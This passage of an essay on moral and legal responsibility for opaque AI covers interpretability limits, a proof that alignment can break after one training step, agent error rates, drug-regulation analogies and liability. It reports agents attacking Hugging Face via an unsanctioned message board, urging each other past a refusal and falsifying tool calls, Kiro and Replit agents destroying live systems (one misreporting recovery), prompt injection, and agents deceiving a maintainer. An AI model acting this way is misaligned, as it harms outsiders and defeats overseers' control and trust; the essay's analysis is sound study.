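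Engineers can also design networks that are easier to check. The aircraft engineers had split one network into 45 to make it faster, and each smaller network had five inputs instead of seven, which left less for a verifier to search. Other researchers are working on automated circuit discovery "with provable guarantees", as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

For a developer, a proof that would take longer than the age of the universe to find is as useless as one that doesn't exist, and she can't reasonably be expected to have found it. This excuses her, but only for not knowing the particular things that would take too long to find out, and she can't tell which those are until she has tried.

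### A terabyte in a paragraph

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability is an impossible task. Researchers, they say, want an account of an enormous model that is both detailed and short enough for a person to grasp. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be at least a billion times shorter than the model. If such a summary captured everything the model does, Hendrycks and Hiscott reason, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

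Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that much of a model's complexity exists to handle exceptions, and that accidents often involve them. A shorter explanation that covered only the typical cases would leave these exceptions out. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

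They also cite disappointing experiments. In 2023 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, spent months identifying which parts of a 70-billion-weight model performed one task. When they slightly changed the format of the task, those parts explained the model's performance less well. In 2025 DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

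The argument about length correctly rules out a single summary that would let a reader work out every answer. But much of a language model's size probably comes from stored facts, and people can understand a store of facts without summarising it. For example, nobody can reduce a telephone directory to a paragraph, but a reader given a short description of how the publisher compiled it can predict that it will list the wrong address for people who moved last month.

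Engineers also don't need the whole explanation at once. They could have a rough overall account, a more detailed one for each type of task, and a description of the individual features and connections. They could then look up only the part that bears on their question. Adolfi and colleagues similarly recommend looking for descriptions at a level between single units and algorithms that people can understand.

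An engineer can rely on looking up one part of a model only if she can safely ignore the rest. The direct route from recipes to chocolate in the model with a planted goal shows that she can't always ignore the rest.

AI systems could read far more of the detail than people can, and they already help to name features. However, some of their reports are easier to check than others. If an AI system reports that a certain prompt will make the model accuse an innocent firm, an engineer can check by running the prompt, but she can't confirm without repeating the search that it looked everywhere and found nothing. So AI-assisted analysis could help a developer find more of the ways her model fails much more easily than it could assure her that she has found them all.

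Hendrycks and Hiscott leave open the possibility of predicting what models will do. They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule, and they recommend studying patterns of activity across many units instead of individual units and circuits. They report using such patterns to make models more honest and harder to attack. If they are right, models could become much more predictable even though much of the opacity will remain, and unpredictability is what keeps a developer from meeting the epistemic condition.

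### Identical answers until the next update

Even if a developer knew everything about her model's current behaviour, further training might change it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of questioning the model can rule this out. Gupta and colleagues cite the result as proof that "black-box" tests, in which testers see only inputs and outputs, can't guarantee how a model will behave after an update. How much the result matters depends on the proof's assumptions.

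Bakman and colleagues start with a list of forbidden pairs, each a question and an unacceptable answer. They call a model aligned if it never gives a listed answer to its paired question, and robustly aligned if this remains true after one training step on a given set of examples. They prove that for practically any list and any examples, however harmless, a model can be aligned but not robustly aligned, and that a tester with unlimited questions can't distinguish such a model from a robustly aligned one.

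The proof uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. A miniature case shows how. Suppose that part of a network multiplies its input x by one weight and then by another:

f(x) = w₂ × w₁ × x

In model A, both weights are 1. In model B, w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. Both models return x for every x, so no test of their answers can distinguish them. A developer then trains each model for one step on a single example, with input 1 and desired output 2. The error is the same in both models, but training shifts each weight in proportion to the size of the other one. With a step size of 0.1, both weights in model A rise to 1.1, and its answer becomes 1.21, a little closer to 2. In model B, w₁ rises to 10.01 and w₂ to 1.1, and its answer becomes 11.011, far above 2.

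Bakman and colleagues do this with matrices in place of single weights. They split the last layer of an aligned network into two layers, W₁ and W₂, then replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, where A is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so the network's answers don't change. But the choice of A affects what the next training step does, and with enough hidden units they can choose A so that the step produces a forbidden answer of their choice. More hidden units let them arrange more forbidden answers this way.

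The formal proof assumes that the network ends in two purely linear layers with at least two hidden units between them, that training minimises the squared error, and that the developer takes a single step of ordinary gradient descent. It also excludes some special cases, such as a model that already gets every training example right and so learns nothing from the step. Most importantly, it proves only that fragile models exist, not that ordinary training ever produces one.

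Bakman and colleagues tested whether real language models could behave like this by training two small ones to be fragile. The table shows how safely one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, responded to harmful requests from a standard test. A score of 1 means that every response was safe.

| Version of the model | Before the update | After one step on general instructions | After one step on mathematics problems |
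|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| Deliberately fragile | 0.954 | 0.085 | 0.923 |

The fragile model passed the test before the update and failed almost completely after one training step on 32 harmless examples. The mathematics problems had little effect, so the weakness depended on what the update contained. The researchers couldn't produce a fragile model that worked with a much smaller training step. They leave open whether anything like this happens unintentionally, although they think milder forms might.

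A developer can largely avoid the problem by testing the updated model before releasing it, because the theorem only limits predictions made before that version exists. The developer can also try a planned update on a copy, or inspect the weights, which differ between models A and B even though their answers don't. An outside auditor who can only ask the model questions has none of these options. The proof is therefore a strong reason to let auditors see inside a model, and to treat a test result as valid only for the version tested. The problem is most troubling for machines that keep learning after delivery, like Matthias's elevator.

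### Ordinary software has the same limits

If these arguments ruled out responsibility for trained networks, they would also rule it out for ordinary software. A program that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has more than 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs. Rice proved his theorem about programs in general, decades before anyone trained a large network. Deciding whether a circuit of logic gates can ever output a 1 is a standard NP-complete problem. A paragraph can't describe every exception in an operating system with tens of millions of lines of code, and a small change can break a program that has passed every test.

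Yet Matthias holds the coder responsible for every error in his program. If limits like these excused the makers of neural networks, they would also excuse the coder, and responsibility gaps would have appeared with the first computers. Alfonseca and colleagues concede part of this. They note that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety, and that nobody can prove opening an application on a phone won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war. People use their phones anyway, with good reason. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt only whether the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

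Matthias could reply that Rice's theorem covers arbitrary programs, and that a coder can avoid the hard cases by dividing a program into simple parts and giving a reason why each one works. Railway engineers go further and use formal verification for software that schedules trains. Training, by contrast, produces weights that work without explaining why, so the maker of a network has to look for the reasons afterwards and may not find them.

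That difference explains why people know so much more about the average program than about the average network, but it lies in how engineers build the two and how good their tools are. Before 2017, specialised tools could verify only networks with 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer. Reluplex could verify networks with 300 units, and its successors can prove modest properties of networks with millions of weights. They may never do the same for a large language model, but no theorem rules it out.

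## Do agents stay unpredictable even if the model is understood?

Even if engineers could calculate what a language model would write in response to any text, they couldn't predict what an agent running on that model would do next week, because much of the text the agent will have read by then doesn't exist yet.

An agent works in a loop. A person sets a goal, and the model writes an action, such as a search, a command or a message. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, which the model uses to write its next action. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the cheapest flight to a conference. The agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the user's card details and buy a ticket without asking anything further.

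The probability of a particular run is a product over all its steps:

P(run) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) × E(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here hₜ is everything in the run before step t, aₜ is the action and oₜ is the result. π is the probability that the model chooses that action, and E is the probability that its surroundings return that result. An engineer who understood the network perfectly would know π but not E, which depends on airlines, websites and other people. She could predict that the agent will pay any fee a website lists as compulsory, but not which websites will list one. Matthias's elevator maker likewise couldn't predict what future passengers would do.

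### Small errors over a long task

Every pass through the loop is another chance to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, and its mistakes are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability rⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

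An agent that makes one mistake in every hundred steps, on average, has a 37 per cent chance of finishing a hundred-step job without a mistake. If it makes one in every thousand, the chance is about 90 per cent.

The steps in a real task are not independent. This sometimes helps, because a mistake can cause a visible problem that the agent then fixes. For example, when a program won't run or an airline's website rejects a date, the agent tries again. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on one step in a hundred. If it fixes nine out of ten of these mistakes before they do any damage, its chance of finishing a hundred-step task without damage rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

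An unnoticed mistake can spoil every step after it. An agent that misreads the date of a conference will compare prices accurately, choose the cheapest flight and pay for it correctly, all for the wrong week. Suppose 100 agents take 100 steps each and make 100 errors in total. If the errors fall at random, about 63 of the runs will contain at least one. If they all come from one agent's early misunderstanding, 99 runs will be flawless and one will be wrong from start to finish. The error rate is 1% per step in both cases, so a developer who knows only that rate can't tell whether to expect many small errors to fix or one complete failure.

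### What the surroundings add

The text an agent reads while working can change what it does. A web page may contain a sentence telling AI systems to drop their task and do something else. The model receives its user's instructions and the page's contents as one stream of text, and it may follow the page instead of the user. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The planted instructions can also come from another AI agent. Shivam, in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, reports that an agent tried to plant malicious instructions for other AI systems during a test in July 2026.

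An agent's tools and permissions can turn a bad idea into an accident. If a chatbot answers a question about a software fault with "delete everything and start again", an engineer can ignore the advice. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was able to act on much the same idea itself. According to *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026), Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a service that reports customers' costs, but it deleted and rebuilt the live system instead. The outage lasted 13 hours and affected customers in mainland China.

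Amazon blamed "user error", because the engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that nobody could have stepped in before the deletion was complete. That is a good reason not to blame the engineer for failing to stop it, but someone had still decided beforehand what the agent could delete. Amazon required two people to approve such changes but had never extended that rule to agents.

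Other agents make prediction even harder because they respond to what an agent does. An engineer can save a copy of a web page and test her agent on it, but a conversation with another agent may go differently each time. When many agents share information, one agent's discovery or mistake can change what hundreds of others do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board on one of OpenAI's internal services and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of those agents took part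 in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Many of the agents were unintentionally given impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. As agents spent more effort on a task, some tried increasingly risky strategies, so the danger per step rose during a run.

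Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, which accurately describes how the original test's scorer checks the way an agent obtained its string. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their strings and passed. Instead they spent days looking for ways to get around a check that didn't exist, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

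The agents also influenced one another. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued. An engineer who had tested the first agent only up to the pause would have recorded a refusal. Some agents did refuse permanently, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

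Tests of single agents can also miss what a group can do. METR judges that the agents on the board reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would inform the others. A test that scores each agent separately would record these runs as failures. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled runs had received work that originated with it. An unusual run by one agent could therefore influence hundreds of others.

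Medsker and Virmani argue that people who audit one model at a time are asking the right question but should ask it about the whole system. They cite Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that catastrophes in complex, tightly connected systems come from interactions among the parts. But their main examples of damage each involve one agent with too much access, so these examples mostly support narrower permissions. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence for their argument.

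Even so, the model was part of the cause. OpenAI had also trained it to collaborate with other agents, and believes this training led to the unauthorised communication. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that agents had shared data without permission increasingly often as the run went on. A developer who had understood this tendency could have expected agents to cooperate on a shared channel if they found one, and to accept goals from one another too readily. But she could not have worked out from the weights that they would find such a channel on 8 July.

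### What OpenAI could have foreseen

The communication began in May, two months before the attack. OpenAI's reports include several occasions when its staff saw part of the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board or see its significance |
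| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board and probing the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and closed the routes it knew about |
| 7 July | No new finding | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |

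Agents rebuilt the board the next day and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the break-in a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

By the end of June, some of OpenAI's staff knew that agents were communicating without permission and probing the network, though nobody could have predicted which servers would be involved or on what day. The company was ignorant largely because information did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests, and a better explanation of the model's weights would not have fixed that.

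OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The version available in July might have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

Agents caused a similar incident at AISI later that month. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times across seven models, with live internet access and the safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. In August it reported that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations across 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

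In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI reports that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm. AISI discovered the activity on the last day of the evaluation and contained it within about an hour.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent, but that figure pools seven models and is weak evidence about any one of them. The test conditions were also deliberately permissive. OpenAI had announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, four days before AISI's evaluation began, so AISI could have known that agents in a cybersecurity test might attack outsiders. It had less reason to expect them to deceive individual people. Shivam reports that AISI had never seen an agent do so in this way.

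### Limits that hold whatever the model does

Nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, but its operator chooses which accounts it can use, which networks it can reach, how much it can spend and what the software records. If an agent can spend at most 500 francs, its operator knows the most it can waste, even without knowing what it will buy. This limit holds whatever the model does and whether or not anyone understands it, provided that the software enforcing the limit works.

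The limit has to cover the kind of harm the agent might cause. In a case Yao takes from the *New York Times*, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. To prevent this, he needed a limit on what the agent could agree to in his name. A spending cap on his card would not have worked, because the agent promised the money without paying it.

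A written instruction doesn't set such a limit. In 2025 Jason Lemkin told an agent on Replit, a coding platform, not to touch his live data. The agent still wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives, then told him wrongly that he could not restore it. Because his prohibition was only an instruction, Medsker and Virmani recommend removing an agent's ability to change live data. But in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents got past the technical barriers it had built through faults that nobody had known about, so Medsker and Virmani's claim that an agent can't override such a restriction is too strong.

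OpenAI now recommends several independent barriers. But barriers that depend on the same faulty service can fail together, like the program versions that Knight and Leveson tested.

An agent's surroundings can greatly affect its behavior even when a barrier isn't perfect. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions from the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI could have used these controls to make an attack much less likely, though they would not have let anyone predict a particular run.

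Every limit has a drawback. An agent without internet access can't book a flight, and AISI allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. But an operator who gives an agent access to a live database has accepted that the agent might damage it, even if she can't say how. She knows something about the range of possible harm and has some control over it, so it is hard to argue that she meets neither of Matthias's conditions.

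Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard propose classifying AI systems by how risky they are and whether anyone answers for them, as medieval English law did with animals. They call a dangerous system a pit bull if it has an accountable owner and a wolf if it doesn't. The Hugging Face attack looks more like a case of a pit bull with a careless owner, because OpenAI launched the agents, ran them on its own systems and eventually shut them down. Harvard Magazine, however, presents the attack as a version of the wolf scenario.

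### Dividing fault by the log

When a developer supplies an agent and someone else uses it, a court has to decide which of them should have set the limit that the agent lacked. Yao proposes to settle this using the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, outputs, tool calls, intermediate reasoning and changes to the system. This doesn't require examining the model's internals, and Yao argues that interpretability is still too uncertain to serve as the main evidence in court.

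A court would ask whether a person set an overall goal and whether the logged subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step. It would also ask whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent did anything irreversible, legally significant or harmful to outsiders without asking for confirmation.

In the Davos case, the sponsorship served Heyneman's goal, but he had neither chosen nor approved it. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The developer or the company deploying the agent may be liable if it let the agent make large commitments without confirmation. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent full authority to sign contracts.

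Yao compares an agent that pursues a goal nobody gave it to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for abandoning the employer's business for one's own. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable, meaning it must pay compensation even if it wasn't at fault. When a person follows an agent's advice, as lawyers did when they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, liability depends largely on whether the software indicated how uncertain its advice was and whether the person checked it.

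Yao would also require developers to meet a "Reasonable Agent" standard. Their agents would have to ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show sources and uncertainty, check regularly that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that reveal tampering.

The proposal works well when an incident has several stages. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had allowed it to find faults, propose repairs and write a blog, but had not reviewed the post. A court could use the log to separate the broad permission, the decision to write the attack and the decision to publish it, and ask who should have required a check at each stage.

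However, it depends on the log being accurate. METR found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. All the falsifications it found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The company that might be liable also usually controls the log, and Yao would let courts hold missing or altered records against the company. Independent investigators would help too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and submit the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by outsiders.

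Even a complete log may record false reasons for an agent's actions. Yao's test relies partly on the subgoals an agent declares, but a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying the one when it had added two numbers by a different method. The logged actions are better evidence than the stated reasons, provided nobody has altered the log.

Long logs are also expensive to read. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Heyneman could hardly have paid that much to dispute a sponsorship. The cost will matter more as agents delegate work, since Weinstock expects some to divide a task among thousands of other agents.

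The Hugging Face attack would also be hard to classify under Yao's scheme. An agent that attacked the company to learn how to pass its own test used unauthorised means to pursue an assigned goal. One that gave up its own test to help the others had arguably adopted a new goal. The same attack could fall under two legal rules. This hardly matters when OpenAI is both developer and operator, but if those were different companies, the classification could decide which of them pays.

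The comparisons with contractors and employees are also weak because an injured person can sue a contractor, or an employee who was acting outside the job, but can't sue an AI agent. Yao fills this gap by transferring liability to the developer or deployer. That doesn't follow from the older rules, which assume that the person who chose the harmful method can be held liable, though it may still be good policy.

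Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the scheme against court decisions, that it is based mainly on American law, and that it can't compensate victims when the liable party has no money. Users may also get into the habit of approving every request. Medsker and Virmani warn that companies often use a required human review to protect themselves from liability, without giving the reviewer enough information, time or authority to stop anything.

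## Can people be responsible for something whose workings are unknown?

Engineers may never fully explain a large model or foresee everything an agent running on it will do. If that alone ruled out responsibility, nobody could be responsible for selling or prescribing the many drugs whose workings no one can fully explain.

General anaesthesia is the oldest example. William Morton, a Boston dentist, publicly demonstrated surgery under ether in 1846, and researchers still dispute exactly how anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not show until 1971 that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, which are involved in pain and inflammation. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood since John Cade reported its effects in 1949, and why it works remains uncertain. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and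 Savulescu, 2026) adds paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain.

Such drugs are a minority among recent approvals. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, classified the new drugs that the American and European regulators approved between 2013 and 2023. They listed the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 American approvals (8 per cent) and 12 of the 424 European ones (3 per cent). Much of the difference comes from 185 drugs that only the American agency approved, of which 32 had an unclear mechanism. The figures exclude older medicines, so the share among all drugs in use may be quite different. Categories such as "enzyme inhibitor" describe what a drug acts on, which doesn't always explain why patients get better.

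Drugs without a known mechanism reach the market partly because of how companies find them. Researchers can start from a target, such as a protein involved in a disease, and look for a compound that acts on it. They can also test many compounds on cells or animals, keep those with a useful effect and look for the target later. *Non-clinical studies required for new drug development* notes that this search may continue during clinical trials, and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved many drugs without a known mechanism or target.

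### What doctors rely on instead

The FDA requires evidence that a drug is safe and has some benefit, but not an account of how it works. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug whose workings are still unclear. A well-understood mechanism can let a company shorten or skip the second phase of trials, but the company still has to test the drug on people.

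The main test is a randomised trial. Suppose researchers assign 4,000 patients at random, half to a drug and half to a dummy pill. If 40 people in the drug group have a heart attack and 20 in the other group do, the drug probably caused about 20 of the 40. The researchers can estimate that the drug causes one extra heart attack per hundred patients without knowing anything about how it does so. They can foresee that more patients will have heart attacks if given the drug, but not which ones. Even afterwards, they can't tell which of the 40 would have stayed well without it.

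Trials also help to set the dose. The helpful dose of lithium is close to the poisonous one, so doctors measure its level in the patient's blood and adjust the prescription. This lets them control the danger even though they cannot explain why lithium helps. With paracetamol, doctors know much more about the harm than about the pain relief. The body turns part of each dose into a toxic by-product, and an overdose produces more of it than the liver can neutralise. This knowledge led to an antidote. Understanding how a product injures people can matter more for preventing harm than understanding how it helps them.

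The label states what the drug is for, how much to take, who should avoid it and which side effects to expect. Regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval because trials miss rare reactions. Under the rule of three, which also limits tests of AI, a trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of a particular reaction can't rule out a rate of one in a thousand. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, and the maker or the regulator can change the label or withdraw the drug.

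Drugs whose mechanism is known still need this monitoring. Merck designed the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, to block one of the enzymes that aspirin blocks but not another that protects the stomach. It withdrew the drug in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial showed an increased risk of heart attacks and strokes.

### Who answers for a dangerous drug

The maker is responsible for testing the drug, manufacturing it consistently and warning of its dangers. The doctor is responsible for choosing it for a particular patient and checking on the results. A doctor who prescribes lithium and never tests the patient's blood can't excuse a poisoning by pointing out that nobody knows how lithium works.

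American law has a rule for products that nobody can make safe. It comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law on civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Section 402A, published in 1965, makes sellers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. Under comment k to that section, an "unavoidably unsafe" product is not defective if the seller has prepared it properly and given proper directions and warnings (reproduced in *Comment k*, Climate Change and Public Health Law Site).

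The comment's main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which quite often had very serious side effects. Because rabies was always fatal, selling and using the vaccine was still justified. The comment also covers new and experimental drugs whose safety nobody can yet promise, provided experience so far justifies using them despite a medically recognisable risk.

A Restatement is not binding until courts adopt it. Hoffman (1993), in *Unavoidably Unsafe Products*, reports that many American courts had adopted comment k over the previous decade, and that most qualifying products were pharmaceuticals. The defence differs between states. In Arkansas, according to Bates and Jackson (2023), the seller must prove that no feasible alternative design would have served the product's purpose at less risk. In Colorado, the defence applies to strict liability claims but not to claims based on a seller's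 express promise that the product is safe. *Unavoidably Unsafe (Comment k)* finds no published Colorado decision on whether the defence applies to negligence claims, although it does not under the state's standard jury instructions.

Comment k protects the seller because the risk is "known but apparently reasonable", so it offers little support to a developer who argues that nobody could have known what its model would do. According to Hoffman, however, courts have in some cases also read the comment as ruling out strict liability for failing to warn of a danger that was scientifically unknowable when the product went on sale.

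The rule can leave an injured patient without compensation even though everyone involved acted well. In *Generic Product Risks*, the law professor Joseph Page argues against comment k and for strict liability. He also finds the comment too ambiguous to settle whether section 402A covers risks that come from a product's design or nature. But the question of who should bear the cost of a justified risk would remain even if pharmacologists could fully explain the vaccine.

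### London's case for accuracy

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used the history of medicine to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. He was replying to the view that experts should be able to justify their advice by explaining the causes at work. A structural engineer can do this for a bridge because engineers know how loads and materials behave. London thinks medicine is different because its knowledge of causes is still fragmentary, so doctors' observations in practice are often more reliable than the theory meant to explain them.

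Treatments based on convincing theories have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting more cancer and dying more often than those who were not. London adds that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually had a theory of why they should work.

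London also points out that a doctor's judgement about an unusual patient may rest on associations that other people can't inspect. If an opaque program diagnoses more accurately than a simpler, readable one, choosing the readable one means more patients will suffer from missed diseases or unnecessary tests. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of some compensating benefit.

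London thinks a high score on a test set is not enough. He wants regulators to limit each system to tasks for which researchers have confirmed its accuracy, much as a drug's label limits its uses. He thinks developers should test each system on data from varied settings and then compare it with existing care in trials that measure effects on patients. He also wants hospitals to keep checking it as medical practice changes.

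One of his examples shows why the task matters so much. Researchers trained a network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated those with asthma as less likely to die than the others. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Using it to decide who could go home would have endangered those patients. London concludes that the hospital should use the system only to answer the question it was tested on. That is good advice, but someone first has to notice that who is likely to die under usual care is a different question from who can safely go home, and reading what the model has learned about asthma is one way to notice.

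### Giving reasons for an unexplained decision

Babic and colleagues agree that people can trust a system without understanding it. They say trust in a drug depends mostly on the trials and on whether the public believes the regulator wants to protect patients. Understanding a system can even reduce trust in it. They imagine a perfectly readable program for allocating donated organs that lowers a patient's chances if they drive a red sports car, and anyone who read it would trust it less.

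Babic and colleagues distinguish a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the action. An appeals court reviewing a trial judge's decision asks whether the stated reasons are sound, and does not usually try to discover what went on in the judge's mind. Babic and colleagues would treat an algorithm's decisions similarly. If a program places Tom low in the queue for a kidney, he is owed a morally acceptable reason for his position, such as other patients' greater need or better chance of survival. Babic and colleagues doubt that a machine should decide which moral principles to apply, so people would have to supply this reason. They hold that if the decision can't be justified, the people responsible for it are to blame.

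They reject the usual automated explanations because these supply neither type of reason. One popular method, LIME, takes a single decision, such as refusing a loan to an applicant called Steve, and fits a simple formula that gives the same answer in his case. The formula might suggest that Steve would have got the loan with a higher income. But it may not reveal why the model refused him, because it resembles the model only near his case, as a straight line can touch a curve at one point without following it elsewhere.

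This criticism of LIME is fair, but it doesn't apply to every method of explanation. Lindsey and colleagues tested a cause inside a language model by replacing its Texas features, which changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento. Babic and colleagues go too far when they say that such reasons are inaccessible in any very complex model.

Their main argument doesn't depend on that claim, and it has a consequence for responsibility. A company has no good reason to publish a false accusation against an innocent firm, whatever happened inside the software, but it might have a good reason to release a search assistant that occasionally makes one, if the benefits are large enough and the company has done what it reasonably can to prevent the errors. Judging that requires knowing roughly how often the errors occur and whom they hurt, so justifying a release requires evidence from testing, even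 if it doesn't require an explanation of the model.

### Accurate advice, worse decisions

In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, the philosopher Stefan Buijsman (2026) challenges the argument from accuracy on its own terms. Buijsman points out that in high-stakes work, an AI system usually advises a person who makes the final decision. Accurate advice improves the outcome only if that person knows when to follow it.

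People often rely on AI systems too little or too much. In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Without help, they were right 55.5 per cent of the time. Another group could revise their answers after seeing those of an AI system that was right 86 per cent of the time, but they scored only 53.9 per cent because they kept their original answer in 72 per cent of disagreements. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those with an AI system that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they put less effort into checking the better one.

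These experiments are stronger evidence that accuracy alone isn't enough than that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that explanations from current tools have made little or no difference in most studies. He argues that they didn't give people a real understanding, since participants were no better at predicting what the system would do next. In a few studies, explanations designed for the task did reduce blind reliance. In another study, people who saw only a chatbot's answers to reasoning puzzles relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it when its accuracy fell.

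He also argues that people need explanations to challenge decisions and correct mistakes. The Munich publishers could show that Google's accusation was false without knowing how the software had produced it. But a loan applicant who accepts the facts in her file and thinks the lender drew the wrong conclusion from them needs to know the lender's reasoning. Philosophers whom Buijsman cites add that she is entitled to an explanation even if it would not change the result, because she should be able to speak up for her own interests and plan her life around the rules.

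London and Buijsman disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Buijsman takes London to say that only accuracy matters, but London also asks for trials that measure what happens to patients when a system is in use. Such a trial would have exposed the problem with the recruiters, because it would have tested the recruiters and the software together. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite these difficulties, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

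He advises keeping the AI's output separate from the final decision. One system suggests tests that would help establish whether a patient has sepsis, and the doctor bases the diagnosis on the results. A health insurer lets software approve claims, but an employee examines every claim the software doesn't approve, without seeing any AI advice. Anyone whose claim is rejected can get an explanation from the person who rejected it. This works if someone has time to make the decision independently. It would not work for a search engine that writes millions of answers a day, or for an agent that people use so that they don't have to make each decision.

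### Where a model stops resembling a drug

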